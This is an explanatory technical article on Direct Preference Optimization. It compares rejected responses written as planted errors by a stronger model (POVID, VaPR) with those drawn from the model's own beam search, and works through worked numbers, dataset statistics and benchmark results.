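# Rejected Responses from a Stronger Model or from the Model's Own Beam Search: Effects on DPO-Style Training

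## What is a rejected response, and what does DPO do with it?

Preference training is a stage in building a language model in which the model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. Each pair has a chosen response and a rejected response, which researchers also call the negative. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a common way to train on such pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

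The rejected response can come from a stronger outside model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which often writes it by adding a mistake to a good answer. It can also come from the model being trained, for instance through beam search, which returns several of the most probable outputs it finds. The choice of source may affect what the model learns, and also makes it harder to tell why a new training method scores better than an old one.

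### The policy, the pair and the reference model

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. Researchers call the model in training the policy and write π(y | x) for the probability it assigns to response y given prompt x. A vision-language model works the same way, with an image in the prompt. For example, the prompt might be a photograph of a kitten running across a lawn and a request for a caption. (*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, by Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), has a similar example, adapted here, in which a caption describes a running kitten as flying.) The policy might give "A kitten runs across the lawn" a probability of one in 20,000 and "A kitten flies across the lawn" one in a million. These probabilities are small because each is the product of one probability per token, which is a word or piece of a word. Taking the natural logarithm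 turns the product into a sum, which is about −9.9 for the first caption and −13.8 for the second.

Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which minimises −log π(y | x) on good responses. On the kitten photograph, SFT makes the "runs" caption more likely. Since probabilities sum to one, other captions must lose some probability, but the SFT loss doesn't single out the "flies" caption. A preference pair contains the prompt, "runs" as the chosen response and "flies" as the rejected one, so it identifies the caption to avoid.

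In the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the SFT model generates both responses and people mark the better one. Their experiments only partly followed this pipeline. For film reviews, they sampled four continuations from their own model for each of 25,000 openings, and a sentiment classifier ranked them. For summaries, they reused human judgments on the outputs of a different, similarly trained model. For dialogue, the pairs came from a large, unidentified model. So since its first paper, DPO has been used with both external negatives (rejected responses written by another model) and own-output negatives (rejected responses generated by the model in training).

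DPO normally starts from two copies of one checkpoint (a saved state of a model). Training changes one copy, the policy, while the other, the reference model, stays fixed as the baseline for measuring that change. When no suitable SFT model existed, as in the dialogue experiment, Rafailov and colleagues made one by fine-tuning on the chosen responses, to reduce the mismatch between their reference model and the unknown model that generated the data.

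### The loss and its gradient

For any response y, the log-ratio records how far the policy has moved from the reference model:

Δ(y) = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

It is zero for every response at the start. A log-ratio of +2 means that the policy now makes the response e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the reference model does. A log-ratio of −3 means about one-twentieth as likely. The DPO loss for one pair is

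loss = −log σ( β × [Δ(chosen) − Δ(rejected)] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant.

The formula comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback. That method first fits a reward model to score responses, then trains the policy to earn high reward, with a penalty of strength β for drifting from the reference model. The best policy under this penalty gives each response its reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives β × Δ(y) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons, the probability that a judge prefers one response to another is σ of the difference in their rewards. The prompt-only term cancels in the difference, and the loss is the negative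 logarithm of the probability that the judge prefers the chosen response to the rejected one. The policy therefore serves as its own reward model, so DPO doesn't need to train a separate one.

With a small β, the penalty for drift is weak, and the difference between the log-ratios has to grow larger before the loss flattens out. Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries. Values of β do not carry over between versions of the loss. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), for example, reports a β of 5 with a length-normalised variant for seven of its eight models.

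Each update moves the policy's parameters against the gradient of the loss, that is, in the direction

β × σ( −β × [Δ(chosen) − Δ(rejected)] ) × [∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)]

The last bracket moves the parameters in the direction that makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The sigmoid factor weights the pair. It equals 0.5 for every pair at the first step, as Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*. It shrinks toward zero as the difference grows, and rises toward one if the policy has moved the wrong way. Rafailov and colleagues give some evidence that the weight matters. When they raised the probability of chosen responses and lowered that of rejected ones without it, the model answered summary requests by repeating the word "when".

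The weight also shifts influence from some pairs to others as training goes on. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, added up the weights each of 1,000 pairs received while they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. After one epoch (one pass through the data), the top tenth of pairs had received 12% of the total weight, close to an even share. After three epochs, the top tenth had received 52%.

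The weight reflects how much training has changed the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, not how plausible the rejected response was at the start. As rejected captions, "Seven invoices melt the kitten" and "A kitten flies across the lawn" both start with a weight of 0.5, and each loses weight only once training has widened the gap between it and the chosen caption.

### One update in numbers

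Suppose β is 0.1 and training has already brought the kitten pair to log-ratios of +2 for "runs" and −3 for "flies". The difference is 5, and multiplying it by β gives 0.5. The loss is −log σ(0.5), or 0.474, and the weight is σ(−0.5), or 0.378. The next update therefore multiplies both gradients by 0.1 × 0.378, or about 0.038, compared with 0.05 at the start of training.

The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected captions can change by different amounts even though their coefficients are equal. The captions differ in a single word and the same parameters generate both, so a change that lowers "flies" can also lower "runs". If the update lowers the log-probability of the chosen caption by 0.04 and that of the rejected one by 0.15, the difference grows to 5.11 and the loss falls to 0.470, although the correct caption has become slightly less likely. The last row of the table shows a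 much more extreme case of the same drift.

| Stage | Δ(chosen) | Δ(rejected) | Difference | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Before the update | +2 | −3 | 5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| After the update | +1.96 | −3.15 | 5.11 | 0.470 | 0.375 |
| Many updates later | −2 | −9 | 7 | 0.403 | 0.332 |

By the last row, the correct caption is about 55 times less likely than before the update and about a seventh as likely as under the reference model, yet the loss has improved. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so +5 and 0 would give the same loss as +2 and −3, or −20 and −25. A small enough gradient step on a single pair will widen that difference (unless the two responses have identical gradients), but it is not guaranteed to make the chosen response more likely.

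*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports this happening when Pythia-410M, a small language model, was trained on Anthropic's dialogue preference data. After the switch from SFT to DPO, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses can both fall while the gap between them widens. As *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues, driving the rejected response toward zero probability is enough to lower the loss, whatever happens to the chosen one.

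When both captions lose probability, other outputs must gain it, and the DPO loss does not specify which ones. Researchers use "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen response's probability and "squeezing effect" for a shift of probability toward the model's single most likely output.

### On-policy and off-policy

Arguments about where rejected responses should come from depend heavily on the terms "on-policy" and "off-policy", which papers use in at least two ways.

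The stricter usage comes from reinforcement learning. In *BPO* (2024), offline training uses a fixed dataset collected in advance, online training adds samples from intermediate versions of the model, and on-policy training is the special case of online training in which the samples always come from the current policy. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) follows the same usage. Its on-policy DPO draws a fresh batch from the current policy for each update, and the paper classes the data of ordinary DPO as both offline and off-policy. *Humanline* (2025) sometimes shortens "online on-policy" to "online", which can blur the distinction.

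Yang and colleagues state the strict meaning of "on-policy" and then adopt a looser one. They call a response on-policy if the reference model gives it a probability above some small threshold, reasoning that fine-tuning does not change a model's sampling probabilities much. *P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same threshold but also calls its pairs on-policy "by definition" because the model generated them.

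The definitions can classify the same caption differently. If GPT-4 writes "A kitten flies across the lawn" and the reference model gives that caption a fairly high probability, it is on-policy by the threshold but off-policy by the strict rule. A caption generated by beam search from the pre-DPO checkpoint is an own-output negative and probably passes the threshold, but the *BPO* scheme counts it as offline data. A fixed threshold could also exclude a long response that the model has just written. If the model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of one half, the whole text has a probability below 10⁻³⁰.

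The label "on-policy" or "off-policy" also applies to each response separately. If a human caption is paired with the model's own mistake, the chosen response may well be off-policy and the rejected one on-policy. The source of each response, the point in training when it was written, and its probability under the model are usually more informative than the label.

### The attribution question

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) observed in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* that work on preference training varied its data, algorithms and evaluations all at once, which made the effect of each hard to isolate. After dozens more algorithms had appeared, Li (2026) made much the same complaint in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, noting that each paper reports results on its own base models, datasets and tests.

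Cooling-Weighted DPO (CW-DPO), which Zhang, Cai and colleagues propose for vision-language models, shows the difficulty. It replaces ordinary SFT with a first stage that also uses negative captions, which gives DPO a different starting checkpoint. It also changes the loss function by multiplying Δ(rejected) by a factor that shrinks when the model already assigns low probability to the rejected caption. In the main experiments, a GPT-4 model writes the rejected captions by making minimal changes to correct ones. A higher captioning score could come from one or more of these. Zhang, Cai and colleagues credit the algorithm, chiefly the new factor in the loss, and support this in part with an experiment that replaces the GPT-4 captions with beam-search ones.

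These ingredients are hard to separate even in principle. The starting checkpoint is normally also the reference model, so changing it changes every log-ratio in the loss, even when the formula and the pairs stay the same. If the rejected responses are the model's own outputs, changing the checkpoint also changes the pairs, because a different checkpoint makes different mistakes.

Researchers can respond by changing one factor at a time. Li compares losses while fixing the model family, the training data and the optimiser. *When Data is the Algorithm* varies the preference dataset while fixing the objective and training settings for each model. Either design can miss an interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, a new loss might help a great deal when the rejected captions are absurd but hardly at all when they are plausible. An experiment with only one kind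 of caption could measure the gain correctly for that kind without revealing the difference. Detecting the interaction takes at least four training runs from the same checkpoint, pairing both the old and new losses with each source of rejected responses.

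## What does a stronger model supply as a rejected response?

A rejected response from a stronger model can be a deliberate mistake or a real attempt that ranked below another response. To get a deliberate mistake, called a planted-error negative, researchers give the strong model a correct answer and tell it to introduce an error. To get a real attempt, they have several models respond to the same prompt as well as they can, ask a judge to rank the responses, and reject one that ranks lower. GPT-4 can produce either kind, but the resulting pairs differ greatly.

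### Honest answers that lose a ranking

*UltraFeedback* (2023) is a dataset of text prompts, each with four completions from a pool of language models, scored by GPT-4. For the detailed ratings, GPT-4 rates all four together so that it can compare them and apply the same standard to each. To make a DPO pair, a researcher takes a high-scoring completion as the chosen response and a lower-scoring one as the rejected response.

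Suppose four responses to a prompt score 9, 8, 5 and 3, and a model much stronger than the policy wrote the 8. If the researcher pairs it with the 9, it becomes the rejected response, even though it may be better than anything the policy could have written. The DPO loss uses only the order within the pair, so training pushes this response down relative to the chosen one, just as it would push down the 3. The strength of the model that wrote a rejected response is therefore a poor guide to how bad the response is. Some experiments on text models deliberately use weak models to write rejected responses.

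The quality of the pairs depends on the judge, since no one knows in advance which answer is worse. A reward model trained only on *UltraFeedback* beat earlier open-source reward models by more than 6% at predicting human preferences, which is some evidence that GPT-4's scores are sound. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), DPO training on the original *UltraFeedback* pairs raised a base model's mean score on four benchmarks from 0.506 to 0.542. About half of that gain came from AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat responses, and the score for following precise instructions did not improve.

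Two models' honest answers usually differ in content, wording, structure and length, so a gain like this doesn't show which difference the policy learned from. Planted errors are an attempt to change only one thing.

### How to plant an error

The conference version of the CW-DPO paper, *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models* by Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), illustrates the idea by changing the caption "Two men are playing poker" to "Two women are playing poker". In another example, a boy's blue sweater becomes red. The captions in each pair differ by one word, and a reader can tell which is right only by looking at the image.

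*Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) introduced POVID, a method that starts with 17,000 examples from the instruction data for LLaVA, an open vision-language model. POVID uses the original answers, which researchers already trust, as the chosen responses.

GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, is given the image, the question and the correct answer, and is asked for a "highly confusing" response. For captions, the response must keep the main meaning of the original but be wrong for the image. The prompt suggests adding an object that often appears in such scenes but is missing from this one, changing the number of objects or the relationships between them, or altering an attribute such as colour. For questions that need reasoning, GPT-4V writes out a reason and a result, corrupts the reason, and changes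 the result only if the faulty reason would lead to a different one, so some rejected responses reach the right result by bad reasoning.

The edit can be much messier than swapping "men" for "women". One of POVID's examples is a photograph of two men in a small boat, one of them standing and watching a television. In the rejected description, the men have fishing poles, the standing man is sitting down, and both are watching the television. The last sentence also replaces "leisurely activity" with "relaxing day on the water", a change that doesn't affect accuracy. The correct description is 89 words long and the rejected one is 107.

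Zhou and colleagues do not describe checking that the edited response is wrong. Zhang and colleagues do not report the prompt or any check for the GPT-4o captions in CW-DPO. HALVA, another method for reducing hallucination (describing things that are not in the image), also relies on planted errors. *Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment* (2025) reproduces HALVA's way of generating negatives by having GPT-4o write the hallucinated descriptions, and finds them less effective than negatives from the model being trained.

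Even unchecked errors can be useful. When Zhou and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO on the GPT-4V edits alone, its score for hallucinated objects in captions fell from 66.8 to 39.6 (lower is better). Adding responses the model itself produced from distorted images lowered the score to 31.8.

### Length and style as accidental clues

The rejected response in the boat example is longer than the chosen one, which could matter a great deal in training. If rejected responses are usually longer, the policy can widen the reward margin between them and the chosen ones by learning to prefer short answers, without using the image. It could likewise learn to avoid phrases that the stronger model habitually uses in its edits.

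Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025), in *VaPR*, measured how common such clues were in earlier synthetic data. They counted the word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the chosen response into the rejected one, and compared the lengths of the two responses. Besides POVID, they examined HA-DPO, which uses annotations from a closed model, and RLAIF-V and CSR, in which the model in training generates the responses. They compared all four with their own dataset, also called VaPR.

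| Dataset | Word edits from chosen to rejected | Average length gap, in tokens | Pairs with a longer rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaPR | 6 | 3 | 79% |
| POVID | 30 | 16 | 76% |
| HA-DPO | 49 | 18 | 59% |
| RLAIF-V | 62 | 15 | 55% |
| CSR | 97 | 27 | 62% |

The contrast is partly due to response length, which varies between the datasets. CSR has only long responses. But among responses of more than 100 tokens, VaPR's rejected responses still differ from the chosen ones by only 19 word edits on average, compared with 53 for POVID and 97 for CSR. POVID's length bias is most consistent in its short responses, where the rejected one is longer in 90% of pairs, by an average of 10 tokens. VaPR's rejected responses also tend to be longer than the chosen ones, but when they are, the average difference is one token.

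### How VaPR controls the edit

Wadhawan and colleagues started with the 665,000 examples used for supervised fine-tuning of LLaVA-1.5. They removed text-only tasks, multiple-choice questions and other unsuitable items, which left about 270,000. They sorted these by keyword into ten categories, such as colour, counting and spatial relations, then sampled examples from each category for GPT-4o to edit, producing 30,000 pairs in total.

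GPT-4o works only from text: the question, the correct answer and a prompt written for that category. The counting prompt, for example, limits it to changing the counts to other realistic numbers and making any further edits that grammar requires. A description of three bears, "an adult bear and two bear cubs", becomes one of seven bears with six cubs. The total and the number of cubs have to change together, or the response would contradict itself and the policy could reject it without using the image.

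Without restrictions, GPT-4o might turn every object orange or change every number to six. The researchers therefore kept a regularly updated list of overused colours and counts, and barred GPT-4o from using anything on it. If an edit broke this rule, GPT-4o could retry once before the example went back into the pool.

GPT-4o produces VaPR's rejected captions in two steps. It first lists the details in the original description, such as a jet's colour or the height of the buildings around it. It is then given a random half to three-quarters of those details and changes each one. In one published example, a green jet in the middle of a road among tall buildings becomes a yellow jet at the side of a road among short ones. A rejected caption can therefore contain many errors, although the rest of its wording hardly changes.

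Three annotators, including some of the researchers, checked each of 500 pairs against its image. They judged content, ignoring length and wording, and found that 97% of the rejected responses met the standard for a plausible but wrong answer. If the same rate holds for the whole dataset, about 900 of the 30,000 pairs do not meet it.

### What training on VaPR achieved

Wadhawan and colleagues used ordinary DPO to train six models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, two sizes each of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL. Across ten benchmarks, scores rose by an average of 6.5% for LLaVA, 4.0% for Qwen2-VL and 1.5% for Qwen2.5-VL, which was the strongest family before training. These gains are relative, so a small rise from a low score can be a large percentage.

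The table shows some of the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. LLaVA-in-the-Wild consists of open-ended questions about images, ConTextual tests reasoning about text within images, and CV-Bench covers counting and spatial relations. POPE tests for hallucinated objects, and NaturalBench pairs similar images that need different answers.

| Further training | LLaVA-in-the-Wild | ConTextual | CV-Bench | POPE | NaturalBench |
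|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 16.8 | 62.1 | 85.9 | 12.7 |
| SFT on VaPR, 30,000 examples | 64.0 | 16.0 | 59.5 | 83.1 | 12.2 |
| DPO on POVID, 17,000 pairs | 67.2 | 18.0 | 61.6 | 85.9 | 13.2 |
| DPO on VaPR, 10,000 pairs | 74.4 | 20.2 | 62.3 | 85.2 | 14.0 |
| DPO on VaPR, 30,000 pairs | 76.2 | 20.6 | 62.9 | 85.4 | 14.5 |

The SFT row is a useful control. It lowered all five scores, so the gains did not come simply from seeing good answers again, and the contrast with the rejected responses probably mattered. (LLaVA-1.5 had already trained on the dataset these answers came from, so they had little new to teach it.)

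The gains are uneven, however. LLaVA-in-the-Wild, ConTextual and MM-Vet, where GPT-4 grades the answers, account for about two-thirds of this model's average relative gain. The average gain on the other seven benchmarks is about 3.6%, and the POPE score fell slightly.

The comparison with POVID supports the case for tighter edits. Under the same training settings, models trained on 10,000 VaPR pairs outscored those trained on 17,000 POVID pairs by an average of 4–5% for LLaVA and 2–3% for Qwen2-VL. During training on POVID, reward accuracy soon reached 1, meaning the policy had raised the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one in essentially every pair. On VaPR, reward accuracy rose more slowly and never reached 1. Wadhawan and colleagues suspect that the POVID model was learning from length and style.

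That is plausible, but their experiment does not isolate it, because POVID and VaPR also differ in their mix of tasks, their prompts and the model that made the edits. A POVID response can also contain several errors, and the errors themselves may make it easier to recognise as wrong. A cleaner test would pad the rejected responses in the VaPR pairs with harmless words and leave the errors unchanged.

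### Is the rejected response really worse?

The main advantage of planting errors in a trusted answer is that the researcher knows what the edit changed, so no judge has to decide which response is better. Wadhawan and colleagues instead tried SIMA, in which the policy writes two responses and picks the better one itself. About 20% of the resulting pairs were exact duplicates, so those pairs contained no preference to learn.

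The guarantee can fail, though. If a man is holding both a phone and a cup, changing "phone" to "cup" produces another true caption. The original answer may also be wrong, and an editor without access to the image can't detect the error. GPT-4V does have access to it, but Wadhawan and colleagues chose text-only editing because they considered language models more reliable with text than vision-language models are with images.

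Some edits introduce only a slight error. In one VaPR example, the question asks about the weather, and both responses answer that it is rainy, but the chosen one mentions "pouring rain" and the rejected one a "light drizzle". Another edit in the dataset places a toilet indoors when it is in a forest. That is a larger mistake, but DPO has no way to account for the difference in severity.

### Is it something the policy would produce?

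A rejected response can be close to a correct answer and still contain a mistake the policy is unlikely to make. Suppose a policy captioning the poker photograph gives "men" a probability of 60% and "women" 1%, and the remaining words are equally likely in both captions. The spoiled caption is then 60 times less likely than the correct one. GPT-4o chooses the edit without access to these probabilities, so it can't target the mistakes this policy tends to make.

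Wadhawan and colleagues later compared the probabilities of responses in POVID and VaPR under the reference model. The chosen responses had similar average log-probabilities, but POVID's rejected responses were less likely than VaPR's. Tighter editing therefore seems to bring the rejected response closer to what the model might write, even though the editing doesn't involve that model.

The term "hard negative" can be confusing because papers define it differently. Wadhawan and colleagues use it for a wrong response that resembles the correct one in style and length. Zhang and colleagues use it for a rejected response to which the policy gives a high average log-probability per token, and call a response with a low average an "easy negative". One unlikely word changes this average more in a short response than in a long one. Replacing "men" with "women" lowers the total log-probability by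 about 4.1, which is 0.82 per token in a five-token caption but only 0.08 in a 50-token description. The same replacement can therefore make the short caption an easy negative while barely changing the average for the long one.

### Does the editor have to be GPT-4?

Generating the VaPR data with GPT-4o cost about $300, or roughly one cent per pair, so price is a minor obstacle at this scale. Relying on a proprietary model is a bigger problem, because the company that runs it can withdraw it. In their evaluation, Wadhawan and colleagues had to rescore the older models with a later version of GPT-4, because earlier studies may have used one that OpenAI deprecated in June 2024.

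They also repeated the editing with Qwen3-32B, an open model. Models trained on its edits reached 99% of the performance of those trained on GPT-4o's. But Qwen3 sometimes changed one detail without changing others that depended on it. When editing a description of a bathroom with a large bathtub, it changed the bathroom to a kitchen but kept the bathtub, whereas GPT-4o also replaced the bathtub with an oven. These errors were most common in captions and abstract reasoning, so the researchers excluded both categories, leaving 8,000 pairs for Qwen3 compared with 10,000 for GPT-4o. The 99% figure therefore applies to the simpler edits, and captions, which CW-DPO trains on, remain untested with Qwen3.

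The result suggests that a stronger model helps plant an error by following a narrow instruction, keeping the rest of the response intact and making the details agree with one another. Its knowledge does not make the rejected response more accurate, since the response is meant to be wrong. A 32-billion-parameter open model was already nearly good enough at changing one colour or number.

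## What does beam search supply as a rejected response?

Beam search uses only the policy's own probabilities, unlike a planted error, which comes from outside the policy. It finds responses the policy is likely to write, whether right or wrong, so their value as rejected responses depends partly on how often they are wrong.

### How beam search works

A language model can score any caption, but scoring every caption is infeasible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ captions of ten tokens. Beam search therefore builds captions one token at a time. As *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) describes it, each step extends every partial sequence by one token, compares the results and keeps the best. The number kept is fixed and is called the beam width.

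This example uses the kitten photograph again, with a beam width of 2. For simplicity, every caption has three words and each word is one token. The first word is "Kitten" with probability 0.5, "Cat" with 0.4 or "Puppy" with 0.1. After "Kitten", the next word is "runs" (0.4), "plays" (0.35) or "sits" (0.25). After "Cat", the same words have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The last word is "outside", "outdoors" or "away", with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 after "Cat runs", and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 after "Kitten runs". The table shows the leading options at each step with their total log-probabilities.

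| Step | Leading options | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kitten (−0.69), Cat (−0.92), Puppy (−2.30) | Kitten, Cat |
| 2 | Cat runs (−1.27), Kitten runs (−1.61), Kitten plays (−1.74), Kitten sits (−2.08) | Cat runs, Kitten runs |
| 3 | Cat runs outside (−1.97), Kitten runs outside (−2.12), Cat runs outdoors (−2.19), Kitten runs outdoors (−2.81) | Cat runs outside, Kitten runs outside |

"Cat" was behind after the first step but led after the second. Greedy decoding, which is beam search with a width of 1, would have dropped it and returned "Kitten runs outside". A width of 2 can also miss the most probable caption. If "outside" follows "Kitten plays" with probability 0.9, "Kitten plays outside" has a log-probability of −1.85, higher than either result. The search misses it because it discarded "Kitten plays" at the second step.

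The two finished captions differ by one word, and both are true.

### Random sampling and diverse beam search

Random sampling draws each token in proportion to its probability. In the example, one sample in ten starts with "Puppy", which is the wrong animal. Beam search with a width of 2 never returns a "Puppy" caption. Sampling can therefore produce occasional mistakes that beam search leaves out. But if "Puppy" were the model's most probable first word, beam search would find the mistake reliably.

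At each step, nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a set share. With a share of 0.9, it would choose between "Kitten" and "Cat" and exclude "Puppy". *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) used this kind of cutoff in beam search, in place of a fixed number of candidates kept at each step, while keeping the search deterministic. The method performed about as well as ordinary beam search on translation and summarisation.

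Diverse beam search reduces the similarity of the candidates by dividing the beam into groups and penalising a group for resembling the others. Suppose there are two groups of one caption each, and the second group's score drops by 1.5 whenever it repeats the first group's word in the same position. If the first group begins "Kitten runs" and the second begins "Cat", the penalty lowers "Cat runs" from −1.27 to −2.77, below "Cat plays" at −2.53. The second group therefore continues with "Cat plays", although it is less than a third as probable as "Cat runs".

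The penalty applies only between groups, so candidates within a group can still be near-duplicates. *BRIDO* (2025), which trains summarisation models on such candidates, uses groups of eight for one dataset and groups of one for another. In *Diverse Beam Search for Increased Novelty in Abstractive Summarization* (2018), making the summaries differ more from each other also made the model copy less from the source article.

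### Are the most probable responses good ones?

Beam search can be a sensible source of rejected responses because the high-probability responses it looks for are not always the model's best. *BRIO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested how closely probability tracks quality in BART, a summarisation model, using pairs of candidate summaries of news articles. It scored each summary by ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a human summary. BART gave the higher-scoring summary a higher probability only 54.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

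The candidates varied a great deal. The best candidate for each article averaged 53.99 on ROUGE-1 (single-word overlap), and the worst averaged 33.48. The candidates came from diverse beam search, so ordinary beam search may produce a narrower spread.

A wider beam also made the output worse. Raising the beam width from 4 to 100 produced more probable summaries but lowered BART's ROUGE-1 score from 44.29 to 42.79.

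Without length normalisation, beam search favours short responses, because every extra token adds a negative number to the total log-probability. Five tokens with a probability of 0.6 each total −2.55, while ten tokens with a probability of 0.7 each total −3.57, so the shorter text scores higher even though each of its tokens is less likely. Length normalisation corrects this by dividing the total by the number of tokens, or by a power of it. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, found that a summarisation model's overall ROUGE score was about 5% lower without length normalisation.

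Length normalisation also increases repetition, because models tend to give repeated text too much probability. On summaries of Reddit posts, it raised the share containing an immediately repeated word or phrase from 0.26% to 0.90%, which is still rare but above the 0.09% in human summaries. Zhang and colleagues describe their beam-search captions as often "semantically simple or repetitive", but give no measurement.

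### When the rejected caption is correct

In their beam-search experiment, Zhang and colleagues generate five candidates and use one at random as the rejected response, provided that it isn't identical to the human caption. Suppose the human caption for the kitten photograph is "Kitten runs outdoors" and the candidate picked is "Cat runs outside". This is a false negative, meaning that the rejected response is as good as the chosen one, and training on the pair teaches the model to prefer one wording of the same fact over another.

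COCO, the dataset in this experiment, has about five human captions for each image, so a candidate could match another person's caption word for word and still be rejected.

The problem should grow as models improve, because a better captioner's most probable captions are more often right. Planted errors avoid it, because whether an edit makes a caption false doesn't depend on the policy's skill.

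The usual remedy is to have another model score the candidates. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026) samples several responses to each prompt, takes the highest-scoring as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected, and requires their scores to differ by at least 0.5. It also filters out near-duplicates, but its threshold catches only almost identical texts and would keep both "Cat runs outside" and "Kitten runs outside".

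*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), which describes the training of the Ling language models, likewise rejects the response with the lowest reward-model score on tasks with definite answers. In some other pairs, the two responses share the same reasoning and differ only in formatting. For these, the developers compute the loss only on the formatting, so that training doesn't penalise valid reasoning in the rejected response.

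Scoring costs more computation, and the lowest-scoring response may be so poor that the policy has little to learn from avoiding it.

### Earlier methods usually scored the candidates

Researchers used beam candidates as training contrasts well before DPO. *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning as Beam-Search Optimization* (2016) most closely resembles the unchecked recipe. It runs beam search during training and requires the reference sequence to outscore the highest-ranked incorrect one by a margin. It counts any sequence other than the reference as incorrect, even a good paraphrase.

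Minimum risk training gives each candidate a cost instead. For translation, Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2017), in *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, used one minus the BLEU score, which measures how many word sequences a candidate shares with a human translation. The loss is the average cost, weighted by the model's probabilities:

risk = Σ cost(u) × p(u) / Σ p(u)

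Both sums run over the candidates u for one sentence. Reducing the risk moves probability from candidates with more error than the current average to those with less. A candidate that differs slightly from the reference can therefore gain probability. BLEU is a crude measure because it doesn't count synonyms as matches, but it distinguishes small differences from large ones.

On German–English translation, risk training improved a baseline model by 2.75 BLEU points. Beam-search optimisation improved a nearly identical baseline by a reported 2.33 points. The comparison slightly favours scoring the candidates, although the two methods also use different loss functions.

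Edunov and colleagues found another problem when the human translation was one of the candidates. The model could learn to give nearly everything a low probability while keeping the human translation slightly more likely than the rest. This ruined the candidates it generated next, so they left the human translation out. A DPO pair made of a human caption and a beam candidate sets up a similar contrast, so it also risks making both responses less likely.

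BRIO applies scoring to summarisation. For each article, the model generates candidates by diverse beam search, and BRIO ranks them by their ROUGE scores against the human summary. Training pushes the length-normalised log-probability of each better candidate above that of each worse one, by a margin that grows with the difference between their ranks. An ordinary SFT loss on the human summary preserves the model's ability to generate text.

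This raised BART's ROUGE-1 score from 44.29 to 47.78. The model now gave the better candidate a higher probability 79.6% of the time. Widening the beam to 100 improved its summaries slightly.

BRIO training also removed an unwanted phrase that BART had learned from the human summaries. In the test set, 331 of 11,490 human summaries contained "click here", left over from web links. The phrase appeared in 96 of BART's summaries and in none of the BRIO model's. Liu, Liu and colleagues suggest that candidates containing the phrase rarely scored well, so training made them less likely. An editor that plants errors in correct answers would probably not target this phrase.

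Zhao and colleagues' related method, sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), ranks candidates by how closely the model's internal representations of them match those of the human text. The best of the four losses they tried penalises the model unless the better candidate in a pair has a higher log-probability than the worse one by a fixed margin. This loss is close to DPO's in form, but it does not subtract a reference model's log-probabilities. The benefits held for models from 50 million to 2 billion parameters. Calibration also nearly removed the need for length normalisation, which suggests that it corrected some of the faults that make probable text bad.

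### SPIN and unchecked samples

SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) is the DPO-style method most similar to the unchecked beam recipe. It uses a human response as the chosen response and a random sample from the model as the rejected one, without checking that the sample is worse. The full method runs for several rounds.

Random sampling gives SPIN some protection against false negatives. If people caption photographs like the kitten one with the same frequencies that the model assigns, each caption appears as rejected about as often as chosen. At the start of training, when every pair has the same weight, the updates that raise and lower a caption's probability therefore cancel on average.

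Beam search breaks this balance. A researcher who picks at random between the two finished kitten captions rejects "Cat runs outside" half the time, although in this example people write it only 14% of the time. Training would then lower the probability of a caption that is both correct and common.

*Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a rough check adds to SPIN. Self-Contrast samples 32 responses from the model and uses a separate embedding model, which turns texts into vectors, to compare each with the human-preferred or otherwise trusted response. In the main chat experiments, it discarded the most similar 75% as possible false negatives and drew the rejected response from the rest. The table shows scores on MT-Bench, which marks chat responses out of ten, for models based on Mistral-7B and trained with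 prompts from two datasets.

| Rejected responses | UltraChat | Nectar |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 5.90 | 6.78 |
| Standard preference pairs | 6.64 | 7.22 |
| One unchecked sample (SPIN, first round only) | 6.55 | 7.06 |
| One filtered sample | 6.75 | 7.28 |
| Eight filtered samples | 6.88 | 7.39 |

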